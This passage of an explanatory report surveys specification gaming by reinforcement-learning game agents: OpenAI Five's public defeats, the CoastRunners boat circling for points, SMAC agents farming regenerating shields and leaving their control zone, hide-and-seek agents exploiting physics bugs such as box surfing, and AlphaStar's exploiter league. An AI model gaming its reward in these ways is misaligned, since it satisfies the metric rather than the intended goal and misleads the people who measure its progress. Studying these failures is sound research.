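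0.01/(N pᵢ),

where N is the number of old versions. If the old version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ makes up for the fact that some versions play more often and so have more chances to lose. Old versions that the current agent beats easily gradually drop out, while those that still win keep coming back.

OpenAI also varied the games themselves. It randomly changed the heroes' starting level, gold, speed, armour and other properties, and picked teams at random from the pool of heroes. To avoid another surprise like the magic wand of 2017, it randomly changed the items that heroes bought. These item changes were based on records of which items people usually buy, which were the only data from human games that the system used. But a hero with randomly chosen items tends to be weaker, so the agents mostly faced unusual items when their opponents were weak.

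OpenAI also changed Roshan, a powerful creature that guards the Aegis. Early in training, Roshan killed every hero that came near, so the agents learned to stay away and never discovered that they had become strong enough to win. OpenAI gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes close to none, so that even weak agents could occasionally kill it. The bots still behaved somewhat awkwardly around Roshan. In their first defeat at The International, they lingered outside its lair and left the map open to their opponents, according to The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros*.

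Randomised training could not make every position winnable. At an exhibition in August 2018, OpenAI let the audience choose the bots' heroes for the third game, and the audience deliberately picked a bad team. Before play began, the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%, and it lost. The network had correctly evaluated the position as a losing one, so the defeat did not expose a blind spot.

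### Opening the system to the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online in an event called the Arena. OpenAI said it wanted to find out how far people could exploit the system or beat it reliably. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick the bots couldn't handle, since many more people would try than in any match against professionals.

3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Without these, the system won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The first defeat came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

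One team, led by a player called ainodehna, won ten games in a row. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes the team's method. The players avoided group fights and attacked in separate lanes, which is known as split-pushing. They killed the bots' creeps before they reached the human base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are near. They used invisibility, which the bots handled badly, to escape ambushes and attack buildings before running away. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the bots' main building was exposed, the players destroyed it before the bots reacted.

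This method exploited habits that self-play had favoured. OpenAI Five's copies tended to fight in groups, so it had probably met few opponents that avoided fighting for a whole game. Berner and colleagues had seen a similar weakness early in training, when the agents won quickly if they got ahead but lost long games to teams that avoided the first fights. Later versions had learned to gather resources when they were behind, but evidently not to deal with a team that avoided fights and raided while invisible, which is a blind spot as defined in this report. Brockman said that further training could improve how the agents handled invisibility but would not change the scripted parts, which he called a clear weakness.

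The bots could not adapt during the event, because OpenAI had frozen the policy a few days earlier and did not train it on the Arena games. A winning method would therefore keep working for anyone able to carry it out, but few could. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that only three other teams won three games in a row, and GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one victory had a 24% success rate. Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. In 2017, by contrast, amateurs had found several such exploits within days.

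However, four days may have been too short for a fair test. After losing to the bots, N0tail of OG said that his team would surely win one game out of five, and after 50 games would win very reliably. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five from competition when the Arena closed, so OG never got to try.

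## Repeatable points in CoastRunners and StarCraft battles

OpenAI Five nearly always won, though it could have gathered gold for half an hour and then lost. Agents in two other games did collect points at the expense of the goal. Both games rewarded an event that could happen repeatedly, and the agents learned to keep it happening. The better-known case, the boat race CoastRunners, had one learning agent, while the other, a set of battles in StarCraft II, had a team of them.

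### A boat that never finished its race

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained with this score as its reward. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well agents race.

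The agent found an isolated lagoon where three targets reappeared some time after being knocked over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit all three just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored about 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than was possible by completing the course normally. Judged by score alone, the agent was better at racing than people, and the problem was visible only to someone watching it drive.

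The circling resembles the behavior of the cyclist in the first section, which gained a point each time it went back and forth. Krakovna and colleagues, writing for DeepMind (2020), treat the points for targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling. These points came with the game rather than from OpenAI, and the game's makers had designed them for players who already wanted to win.

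Dharna and colleagues argue that the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the behaviour. The same rule would probably not have produced a boat that circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. To spot the flaw in advance, a designer would have needed to know that the targets come back, how soon, and whether a boat can reach several of them in that time.

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. An agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could rate the agent's attempts, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing a race usually matters. They warned that this kind of inference could go wrong. For example, an agent might learn from racing games that driving off the road has minor consequences, then assume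 the same where the consequences are serious. They did not report trying any of these remedies on CoastRunners.

### Battles in which every soldier learns

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), is a set of small battles that researchers use to compare methods of training teams. In the full game of StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands it. SMAC keeps only the fighting and gives every unit in one army its own agent. In the paper's experiments, the agents share one neural network, as OpenAI Five's heroes do, but each acts only on what its own unit can see. Each agent can move its unit in four directions, stop it, or have it attack a particular enemy within range.

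The game's software controls the enemy army. A battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. In some of the 14 scenarios the armies are equal, while in the most lopsided one the agents have two units against 64. Most scenarios require coordination. For example, the units should fire together at one enemy at a time, without wasting shots on an enemy that is about to die anyway.

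All the agents receive the same reward, as OpenAI Five's heroes did at a team spirit of 1. By default, they earn one point for every point of damage they do, 10 for every enemy they kill and 200 for winning. The benchmark then scales these points so that the total for a battle is at most about 20. According to *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which presents a simplified rebuild of the benchmark, the scaling divides the points by the enemies' combined health and shields plus all possible bonuses, then multiplies the result by 20.

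Researchers can also choose a sparse reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. But Samvelyan and colleagues encouraged everyone to use the default so that results would be comparable, and *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2025) still used the same bonuses of 10 and 200. A shared benchmark makes a flawed reward harder to replace, because new results would no longer be comparable with old ones.

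### How the agents farmed shields

Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields as well as hit points. Attackers must deplete a unit's shields before they can reduce its hit points, and the shields refill if the unit takes no damage for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the reward covered damage to both shields and hit points, so the agents learned to let a Protoss unit's shields recover when they could have killed it, then attack it again and repeat the cycle.

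A hypothetical battle shows why this earned reward. Suppose the only enemy has 100 hit points, which do not recover, and 50 shield points, which do. The agents can kill it directly, or they can repeatedly remove its shields and let them refill.

| Refills before the kill | Reward for damage | Bonuses for the kill and the win | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 210 | 360 |
| 1 | 200 | 210 | 410 |
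| 10 | 650 | 210 | 860 |

The bonus for winning doesn't discourage farming, because the agents collect it no matter when they kill the enemy. Raising it from 200 to 2,000 would add 1,800 to every total, so the last row would still be the highest. A time limit caps the number of refills, but the best plan is still to farm until shortly before the limit, then kill the enemy to collect the bonus.

Discounting can make farming unprofitable. Suppose the agents have just removed the shields. If attacks take no time, killing the enemy now earns 100 + 10 + 200 = 310. Waiting k steps for the shields to refill and then killing it earns 360, but k steps later. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and with that value waiting pays only if

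360 × 0.99^k > 310,

which holds for refills of up to 14 steps. With the half-second steps that Michalski and colleagues use, that is seven seconds. If one refill is worth waiting for, so is the next, because the agents then face the same choice again. Here the size of the win bonus does matter, since delay now has a price. Without the bonus, waiting would pay for refills of up to 37 steps. In a larger battle waiting may cost less, because the agents can fight other enemies while one recovers.

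### Charging for the refill

Potential-based shaping, described in the first section, removes the net reward from such a cycle. If the potential is minus the enemy's remaining hit points and shields, it starts at −150. When the agents remove the shields, the potential rises to −100 and they earn 50. When the shields refill, it falls back to −150 and they lose 50. Without discounting, these rewards add up to zero. A kill earns a total of 150 for damage no matter how many times the shields refill first, and the agents still get feedback on every hit.

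In practice, this means reducing the reward for damage by whatever the enemy recovers. This stops the farming but doesn't make the reward equivalent to winning. The full guarantee holds only if every finished battle ends at the same potential, but a lost battle ends with enemies alive and a potential below zero. A team can therefore still earn reward by doing heavy damage in a battle it loses.

SMAC includes a reward that subtracts recoveries, but it isn't the default. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on a method for training teams, explains how the code calculates the default reward. At each step, the code adds up the health and shields the enemies lost, subtracts any they recovered, and adds the bonuses for kills. It then takes the absolute value, which keeps the reward from falling below zero. If the enemies recover 20 points in a step while nobody attacks them, the sum is −20 and the agents receive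 +20. In the invented battle, each cycle would therefore give the agents a reward of 100 instead of 50, because they would be rewarded both when the shields recovered and when the agents removed them again.

An optional setting leaves out the absolute value, so agents lose reward when enemies recover. *UneVEn* compared this setting with the default for two standard training methods. On most maps the choice made little difference, but on some the optional setting gave better results, possibly because the default can reward agents for letting enemies recover.

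The same setting can also penalise damage to the agents' own units, which the default reward ignores. This brings the reward closer to what a careful general wants, but can make it harder to learn from. When *UneVEn* weighted these losses at half the value of enemy losses, the standard methods still won almost every battle on the maps it tested. At equal weight, the same methods failed on many maps, including one that is normally easy. Early in training, an agent that attacks alone mostly gets hurt, so it may learn to hold back even though a joint attack would win.

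### A rebuilt benchmark that made healing profitable

Michalski and colleagues noticed that SMAC's code subtracts enemies' recovered health from the reward. They thought this was unintended, since it can punish agents for healing they did nothing to cause, so they left it out of *SMAClite*. In doing so, they unintentionally tested what happens when healing doesn't reduce the reward. Their description of SMAC's code seems to conflict with the one in *UneVEn*, but each fits some situations. Under the default formula, healing lowers the reward in steps when the agents do more damage than the enemies recover, but earns reward in steps when nobody attacks.

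In one *SMAClite* scenario, each side has a medivac, a unit that heals its side's soldiers. The trained agents killed the enemy medivac last and stopped shooting at wounded soldiers so that it could heal them. They scored 24.63 on average, above the scaled maximum of 20. The best methods barely reached 17.5 here in the original benchmark. Other differences between the two versions may contribute to that gap, but a score above 20 can only come from damage to health that the enemies had recovered.

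The subtraction that Michalski and colleagues removed was therefore a useful protection. They correctly objected that the agents may lose reward in a single step through no fault of their own, but this matters less over a whole battle, because the agents earn the reward back when they do the same damage again.

Dharna and colleagues write that a patch ended the shield farming in SMAC, but they do not describe the patch. The default reward that *UneVEn* documented in 2020 could still give agents points when shields refilled. The published win rates suggest that this seldom kept well-trained agents from winning. The strongest method that Samvelyan and colleagues tested won between 97% and 99% of battles in three scenarios where both armies are Protoss. Running out of time counts as a defeat, so its agents can rarely have farmed until the limit. They may still have let some shields refill before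 winning, which a win rate would not show.

### Letting the game's own AI fight

An agent rewarded only for winning can't farm points for damage. But in SMAC's first experiments without shaped reward, agents learned to walk out of the area where they had control, the case mentioned in the first section. StarCraft II's built-in AI was winning the battles, and the agents received the reward. Jakob Foerster, another member of the SMAC team, told Dharna and colleagues that the reward rose during training and that the researchers thought the agents were learning to win small battles.

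Under SMAC's sparse reward, untrained agents that lose nearly every battle earn close to −1 on average. As a rough comparison, Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple hand-written program that sent the whole team against the nearest enemy. It won 90% of battles in one scenario with equal armies, which would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per battle. It won none in nine of the 14 scenarios, but Foerster described StarCraft's own AI as "pretty competent". The units only had to walk far enough to make use of that AI, whereas to win by themselves they had to learn to control a single unit and coordinate with the others.

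The enemy may also have been easy to beat. Samvelyan and colleagues set the opposing AI to "very difficult", but Michalski and colleagues doubted that the AI had much effect. In three scenarios, they changed the difficulty level and then removed the AI player, and agents acting at random earned exactly the same rewards each time. Michalski and colleagues concluded that the enemy units only follow an order in the map file to march to a certain point and attack whatever they meet. If the enemies in Foerster's experiments behaved this way, a program that directed its units would have had an advantage.

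Agents trained against a fixed enemy also learn a best response to one script, which may fail against other opponents. SMAC-HARD, a later extension, lets researchers supply other enemy strategies. *SLICR* (2026) uses it with trained opponents and measures how many enemies the agents eliminate. Unlike the reward for damage, this count does not go up when an enemy recovers.

The SMAC team responded to the runaway units by changing the boundary logic so that leaving the area no longer brought in the built-in AI. StarCraft II units also normally fight back without orders when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents in the published benchmark modified units that don't. The benchmark's code page, WhiRL's *SMAC*, links to instructions for making more of these units. The modification was meant to encourage agents to find tactics for themselves, but it also prevents a related shortcut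 in which units stand still and only fight back automatically.

Rewarding only wins thus removed the reward exploit but exposed an exploit in the environment. The gap in the boundary had probably been there all along. Shaped reward had given the agents a reason to stay and fight, because they earned reward from the first hit. When only wins counted, they had to find a way to win by chance, and walking away was probably much easier to find than good teamwork.

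Shield farming can show up in the figures researchers collect during training, because the reward may rise without a matching rise in wins, or exceed its supposed maximum. When agents hand over control, the team does win, so the reward and the win rate rise together, as they would if the agents were learning to fight. Foerster and his colleagues discovered this trick only when they watched the battles.

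## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited the physics engine

The StarCraft agents that walked out of their zone of control exploited a single gap in the software around their game. Agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek found several, and the company published one of them as part of its main result. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. The researchers rewarded only hiding and finding, so the agents had to discover for themselves how to use the boxes and ramps in the arena.

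### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with rooms and movable boxes and ramps. The layout changes from game to game. MuJoCo, a physics engine, calculates how the agents and objects move and collide. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can also turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock an object in place so that only its own team can release it. It sees only what is in front of it and unobstructed.

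A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. In a perfect game, one team therefore earns 144 points and the other loses 144. An agent that goes outside a square 18 metres wide loses 10 points.

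The hide-and-seek agents had no shaped reward to exploit, unlike the StarCraft agents, which could exploit one involving shields. They received no reward for handling objects, so moving a box could increase their reward only by helping them hide or find someone.

OpenAI trained the agents through self-play, with the software it had used for OpenAI Five. According to Thor Benson's 2019 article for Inverse, about 4,000 games ran in parallel and training took five days.

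### Six stages

Over nearly 500 million games, the two teams went through six stages. The count for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the counts for the other five come from Baker and colleagues.

| Stage | Team | Appeared after about | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | The first games | Running away and chasing |
| 2 | Hiders | 25 million games | Building forts from boxes and walls |
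| 3 | Seekers | 100 million games | Pushing a ramp up to the fort and climbing over |
| 4 | Hiders | 110 million games | Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them |
| 5 | Seekers | 380 million games | Riding to the fort on top of a box |
| 6 | Hiders | 458 million games | Locking every box before building |

Each stage created the problem that the next one solved. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, a sequence of new tasks that competing agents create for one another as they adapt. Joel Leibo and three colleagues at DeepMind had described the idea earlier in 2019. As Quanta Magazine reports, they argued that innovations arise when something upsets a stable situation and old strategies stop working.

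In hide-and-seek, the seekers first learned to chase the hiders. Hiders in the open then had trouble staying out of sight, so they learned to build forts by blocking the doors of a room or pushing boxes together while the seekers were frozen. The seekers could then use ramps to get over the walls of the forts.

Some made-up numbers show why ramp use had to wait for the forts. Suppose a seeker that chases hiders in the open sees them for 100 of the 144 steps, which earns it 100 − 44 = 56. If it fetches a ramp first, it sees them for only 60 steps and earns 60 − 84 = −24, so the detour costs 80 points. Against hiders in a fort, chasing earns −144, because the seeker never sees anyone. Climbing in with a ramp gives it 60 steps of sight and again −24, which is a gain of 120. If the hiders build a fort in a share f of games, always fetching a ramp pays when

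120f > 80(1 − f),

which means when f is above 0.4. A seeker that stumbled on the ramp trick before then would have lost points by it, and training would have made the trick rarer.

The seekers needed 75 million games to learn to use ramps, but the hiders needed only about 10 million to respond. The hiders could already move and lock boxes, and moving and locking ramps takes the same skill. Nobody earns reward during the preparation phase, so a hider with time to spare also loses nothing by locking a ramp that no seeker would have used. This may be why the stages built on one another, whereas the baiting in Dota 2, which reduced the bot's health every time, faded once its opponents had learned to hold back.

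None of the first four strategies had surprised Baker and colleagues, according to Quanta Magazine, and they expected ramp defence to be the last. The seekers began to ride boxes about 270 million games later.

### How a seeker rides a box

When the hiders locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, the seekers could no longer move them but could still climb them. The seekers learned to push a box that the hiders had not used in their fort against a locked ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box, which was too high to climb without a ramp. They then grabbed the box beneath them and rode it across the arena to the fort, where they could look over the wall or jump in. OpenAI's team called this box surfing.

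The hide-and-seek agents can ride a box because the simulator applies the force that moves them whether or not they are touching the floor. An agent that has grabbed a box takes it along when the agent moves, even when standing on top of it. This would fail outside a simulator, because a person standing on a crate and holding on to it can't push against the ground, and the forces between the person and the crate cancel.

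The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, which left the seekers nothing to ride. Learning to do this took another 70 to 80 million games, much longer than learning the defence against ramps. The hiders had only 96 steps to lock everything and shut themselves in, so they may first have had to get faster at both.

### Runaway hiders and vanishing ramps

OpenAI's 2019 post on the experiment described three other ways in which the agents had exploited the environment.

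Before OpenAI penalised agents for leaving the play area, some hiders learned to pick up an object, hold it between themselves and the seekers, and run away forever. They had a head start of 96 steps and no boundary to stop them. Accounts differ on how common this was. Packt Hub, which summarised the post when it came out, reports that hiders ran off with a box only "in rare cases". Dharna and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the hiders took a wall with them and would always win. The two accounts are compatible if few hiders learned the trick but those that did were unbeatable. If they conflict, the earlier one is probably the better guide to frequency, because it follows the team's own wording.

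The accounts of the repair also differ slightly. The 2019 post mentions only the penalty, while Dharna and colleagues add that the team put walls around the arena. The penalty alone is a strong deterrent, since losing 10 points once cancels the reward from ten steps of perfect hiding.

Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the arena by pushing them into a corner at just the right angle, which sent them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Locking a ramp also stops seekers from using it, but the designers gave the agents that action, and they meant the walls to be solid. The trick probably works because a physics engine simulates motion in small time steps and may let colliding objects overlap slightly before it pushes them apart. A hard push at an awkward angle can then force an object far enough into a wall that it comes out on the other side.

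The seekers could also launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

OpenAI changed the reward to stop the endless running. Its post mentions no fix for the vanishing ramps or the launches, and OpenAI kept box surfing in the game as the fifth stage. One practical difference is that the seekers could not counter endless running, so the hiders had no reason to learn anything else. The hiders could counter box surfing, which led to a sixth stage.

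### Exploit or tool use

OpenAI's researchers have described box surfing both as a sign of progress and as a problem. Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected it but found it exciting when it happened, and the paper includes it among the strategies that show increasingly sophisticated tool use. But in the paper's closing discussion, Baker and colleagues list surfing alongside the runaway hiders as an example of agents exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment. They call for research into building environments without these "unwanted behaviors". In its Twitter announcement of the work, quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI wrote that the agents had ended up using tools "to break our simulated physics". Dharna and colleagues call surfing the exploitation of a bug.

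Surfing looks like an environment exploit under the two questions from the first section, about the designers' goal and the rules they intended. It helps seekers find hiders, which is the goal OpenAI set them. But the designers wanted agents to learn physically grounded skills, and surfing depends on a force that pushes an agent along without anything to push against.

Box surfing counts as an exploit because OpenAI was using hide-and-seek to study skills that might matter elsewhere, and no robot could surf on a box in this way. If the game itself were the point of the experiment, one could convincingly object that nobody at OpenAI had thought about this rule until a seeker broke it, and that moving while off the ground is part of how this world works, just as knights in chess can jump over other pieces.

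Much of the manoeuvre doesn't depend on the flaw, however. If the simulator moved only agents that were touching the floor, a seeker could still push a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and see over walls, which is real tool use. With two seekers, one could perhaps push the box across the arena while the other stood on top, and few people would call that an exploit. The exploit is only that a single seeker can move the box while standing on it.

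### Progress that the reward doesn't show

The agents' reward would be a poor way to detect these behaviors. One team's gain is the other's loss, so if both improve at the same rate, their rewards stay flat, as they would if neither learned anything. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against using reward to track progress between teams that adapt to each other. Skill ratings such as TrueSkill can show that the newest agents beat older ones, but not whether they do so with a new strategy or by carrying out an old one better.

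The team also tracked how the agents handled objects. For example, a sudden rise in the distance ramps travel suggests that some agents have found a use for them. But this measure can be ambiguous too, because it doesn't show where the ramps went. The distance rises both when hiders drag a ramp to the edge of the arena and when seekers drag one to a fort.

OpenAI tested what the hide-and-seek agents had learned by training them further on five other tasks, such as counting objects and building from a blueprint. It compared them with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had been rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely seen. The last group had no opponents, and in the arena they moved objects around without evident purpose. This supports the view that competition produced the forts and ramp tactics.

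The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than the others on many of the five tasks, but they didn't learn much faster. They could place boxes precisely enough to build a shelter in their own game, but couldn't apply this skill to other tasks with only a little more training. OpenAI suspects that the skills were too entangled with the situations in which the agents had learned them. Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart, speaking to Quanta Magazine, asked whether such work aims to train agents for one niche or to enable them to solve problems they have never met. The modest results suggest that these agents had mostly learned to handle their own game.

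### How regularly the stages appear

Baker and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, each with a different random seed. Three runs can show that the sequence of stages was repeatable, but they are too few to estimate how often a run would skip a stage or find a different exploit.

The later stages also depended on the batch size, the amount of play used for each policy update, which OpenAI counted in sequences of ten steps. At 32,000 sequences and above, a larger batch made training much faster but hardly changed the number of games the agents needed. With batches of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the games OpenAI allotted, though they might have with more. The smaller batches probably fell short because an untrained seeker very rarely uses a ramp to get over a wall, so a small batch often contains too few of these successes to outweigh the noise.

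A small-scale test can miss exploits that would appear in a larger run. The flaw that permits box surfing is present from the first game, but a test won't reveal it if the agents never learn to lock the ramps away.

The number of stages also depended on how much the games varied. When the team reduced the variation in the number of agents and objects, their shapes and the layout, some versions produced only four stages and others only two. In some cases the hiders used a simpler strategy, running around with a box as a moving shield.

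Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) later reproduced the first four stages, from running and chasing to ramp defence, in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*. They used a small version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box, one ramp and a single room with a door. Yi Wu worked on both this study and the original experiment, so the reproduction is not fully independent.

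Chen and colleagues' method stores earlier situations and often restarts play from those in which the agents seem to have the most to learn. When the hiders were learning to build forts, for example, many games began with them already inside the room. The agents needed half as much play as with ordinary self-play. This suggests that much of the time between stages is spent waiting for the right situation to come up by chance. Surfing had little opportunity to appear in this version of the game because the hiders need the only box to block the door.

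*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is weaker evidence despite its title. Its agents can fly. Its training also moves them through four preset levels of difficulty as their reward rises, so competition between the agents is no longer the only source of new tasks.

The most recent test, described in *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the group MirroS, used foundation models as players. These are large models that have learned from broad data before they play. They see the arena through generated video images. After each round, they work out what went wrong and write the lessons into a playbook for the players in the next round. The players began building shelters and using ramps within a handful of games, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed tens of millions.

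The MirroS team warns against treating this as a direct comparison of efficiency, because its players already knew what walls and ramps are for, whereas OpenAI's agents started from random behaviour. Building shelters and using ramps look like natural strategies for the game, since two such different learners arrived at them. Box surfing is different because general knowledge of boxes would not suggest it, and an agent has to discover that in this particular simulator it can push itself along without touching the ground.

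## AlphaStar and training against agents that look for weaknesses

In hide-and-seek, the two teams exposed each other's weaknesses as a side effect of trying to win. DeepMind trained some agents specifically to expose weaknesses when it developed AlphaStar, a system that plays the full game of StarCraft II. Alongside the agents meant to play people, it trained exploiters, whose only task is to beat one particular agent or group of agents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the method.

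AlphaStar plays one-on-one games and earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. It gets no reward for damage, so it cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly damaging shields that regenerate, as the agents in the small StarCraft battles did. DeepMind was more worried that its agents would learn strategies that beat only each other.

### How self-play goes in circles

Learning to beat your latest copy makes you stronger overall only if it also means beating the older ones. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent v has a rating f(v) and its result against an agent w is simply

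f(v) − f(w).

Self-play suits transitive games, in which an agent that beats another also beats every agent the other one beats. In a cyclic game, each agent's wins are balanced by losses to others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

The cyclic part of a game can make an agent go in circles even if it always learns to beat its last opponent, as an invented example shows. Strategies A, B and C have ratings of 1, 0 and −1, so on ratings alone A would beat B by 1, B would beat C by 1 and A would beat C by 2. The cyclic part works like rock-paper-scissors, adding 3 to A's margin over B, B's over C and C's over A. In total, A beats B by 4 and B beats C by 4, but C beats A by 1. An agent that starts with C and always learns the best response to its latest copy moves to B, then to A, then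 back to C, although A is the best strategy on average.

Training against older opponents helps. Against an equal mixture of the three strategies, A earns 1 on average, B earns 0 and C loses 1, so the best response is A. In fictitious self-play, an agent trains equally against all of its past versions. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post, from October 2019, reports that even this did not produce strong StarCraft agents. The agent wastes many games on opponents it always beats. An average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that beats 99 past versions and always loses to the hundredth wins 99% of its games, so it has little to gain from fixing the problem.

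Testing against a finite set of opponents cannot rule out such a weakness. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a strategy that looks inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. Rock, for example, looks inferior to someone who knows only rock and paper.

### Rushes in the first league

DeepMind called its pool of competing agents a league. Its January 2019 post, *AlphaStar*, describes an early league in which all agents played the Protoss race. At first the agents favoured what players call cheese, meaning risky surprise attacks in the opening minutes. Some rushed by building Photon Cannons, which shoot at nearby enemies, next to the opponent's base. Others rushed with Dark Templars, invisible soldiers that an opponent can't fight without a way to detect them.

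Human players have used both rushes for years, so these were neither reward hacking nor unanticipated strategies. The rushes work against opponents who don't know how to defend. An attacker whose rush fails usually falls behind, because it spent resources on the attack while its opponent invested in its economy. Later in training, new agents learned to beat the rushes and agents in the league stopped using them, much as the Dota 2 bots stopped baiting once their opponents had learned to hold back. DeepMind doesn't describe the defences.

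Later agents used more unusual strategies. Some built more workers than a base normally has, and some sacrificed two Oracles, a kind of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers. After losing to AlphaStar, the professional player TLO said AlphaStar had used strategies he hadn't thought of.

### Main agents and exploiters

The final league had 12 learning agents, four for each of the game's three races. They trained for 44 days. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new "player" for others to practise against, and had created almost 900 by the end.

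| Agent | Number | Main opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and all past players | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | One time in four |

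A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents, which are the ones that will eventually play people. Its strategy may be one that any other opponent would beat easily, but it is still useful because the main agents have to fix the weakness to beat the exploiter's frozen copy. A league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the league can counter. Its strategy can also be fragile, because no main exploiter trains against it.

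A reset returns an exploiter to the policy it started with, which imitates human players. Without resets, an exploiter would probably become another good all-round player with settled habits. Resetting it gives it a chance to find a different weakness.

A new exploiter may lose to the main agents so often that it learns nothing. If it wins less than 20% of the time against them, it plays about half its games against their earlier versions until it catches up.

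### Choosing opponents by how often they win

Main agents play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and old versions of the main agents that the current ones can no longer beat. If none of these opponents are worth practising against, the agents use those games for self-play too.

The system picks past players by how much trouble they cause. If the agent beats player i with probability xᵢ, the chance of meeting that player is proportional to

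(1 − xᵢ)^p,

where p is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Exploiters that need easier practice use xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) instead, which is largest for evenly matched opponents. Suppose there are three past players, and the agent beats them in 90%, 50% and 20% of games.

| Agent's win rate | Equal choice | p = 1 | p = 2 | Favouring even matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
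| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

For p = 1, the three weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so the most difficult player gets 0.8/1.4, or 57%, of the games. In the earlier case of 99 beaten versions and one unbeaten, the formula assigns every such game to the unbeaten version. OpenAI Five's training also favoured past versions that still won, but it had no agents dedicated to finding faults.

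Balduzzi and colleagues argue against concentrating on weaknesses. They show that training rock against paper makes rock more like scissors, and that if all three strategies train against the one that beats them, they become more alike and the population loses variety. They recommend training each agent against those it already beats, which produced stronger populations than self-play in two games about dividing up resources. AlphaStar's main agents do the opposite, so the league needs other sources of variety. Frozen players and exploiter resets provide some of it, and human games provide much of the rest.

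### Why the agents kept copying people

An agent that fights well with ground troops will play worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Trial and error therefore tends to keep it using ground troops. This is the same kind of local optimum that kept OpenAI's five heroes in one lane.

DeepMind used human games in three ways to prevent this. All agents began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind penalized them when their choices drifted from what they had learned by imitation. The main agents also sometimes received a shaped reward for following a strategy from a randomly chosen human game, including its first 20 buildings and units.

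Unlike the points in CoastRunners, this shaped reward is hard to collect by repeating the same action. It depends on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human one, so repeating a step makes the two orders less alike. But it also limits what the agents discover, since it draws them towards openings that people already use.

### What each part of the league contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league separately in a smaller set-up, with one map, only Protoss and shorter training. They measured strength in Elo points, with a bot that never acts at 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot at 603. Main agents alone reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised them to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824. The leagues as a whole improved even more, scoring 6%, 35% and 62% on a measure in which each league fields its best mixture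 of players against a rival league.

A second comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

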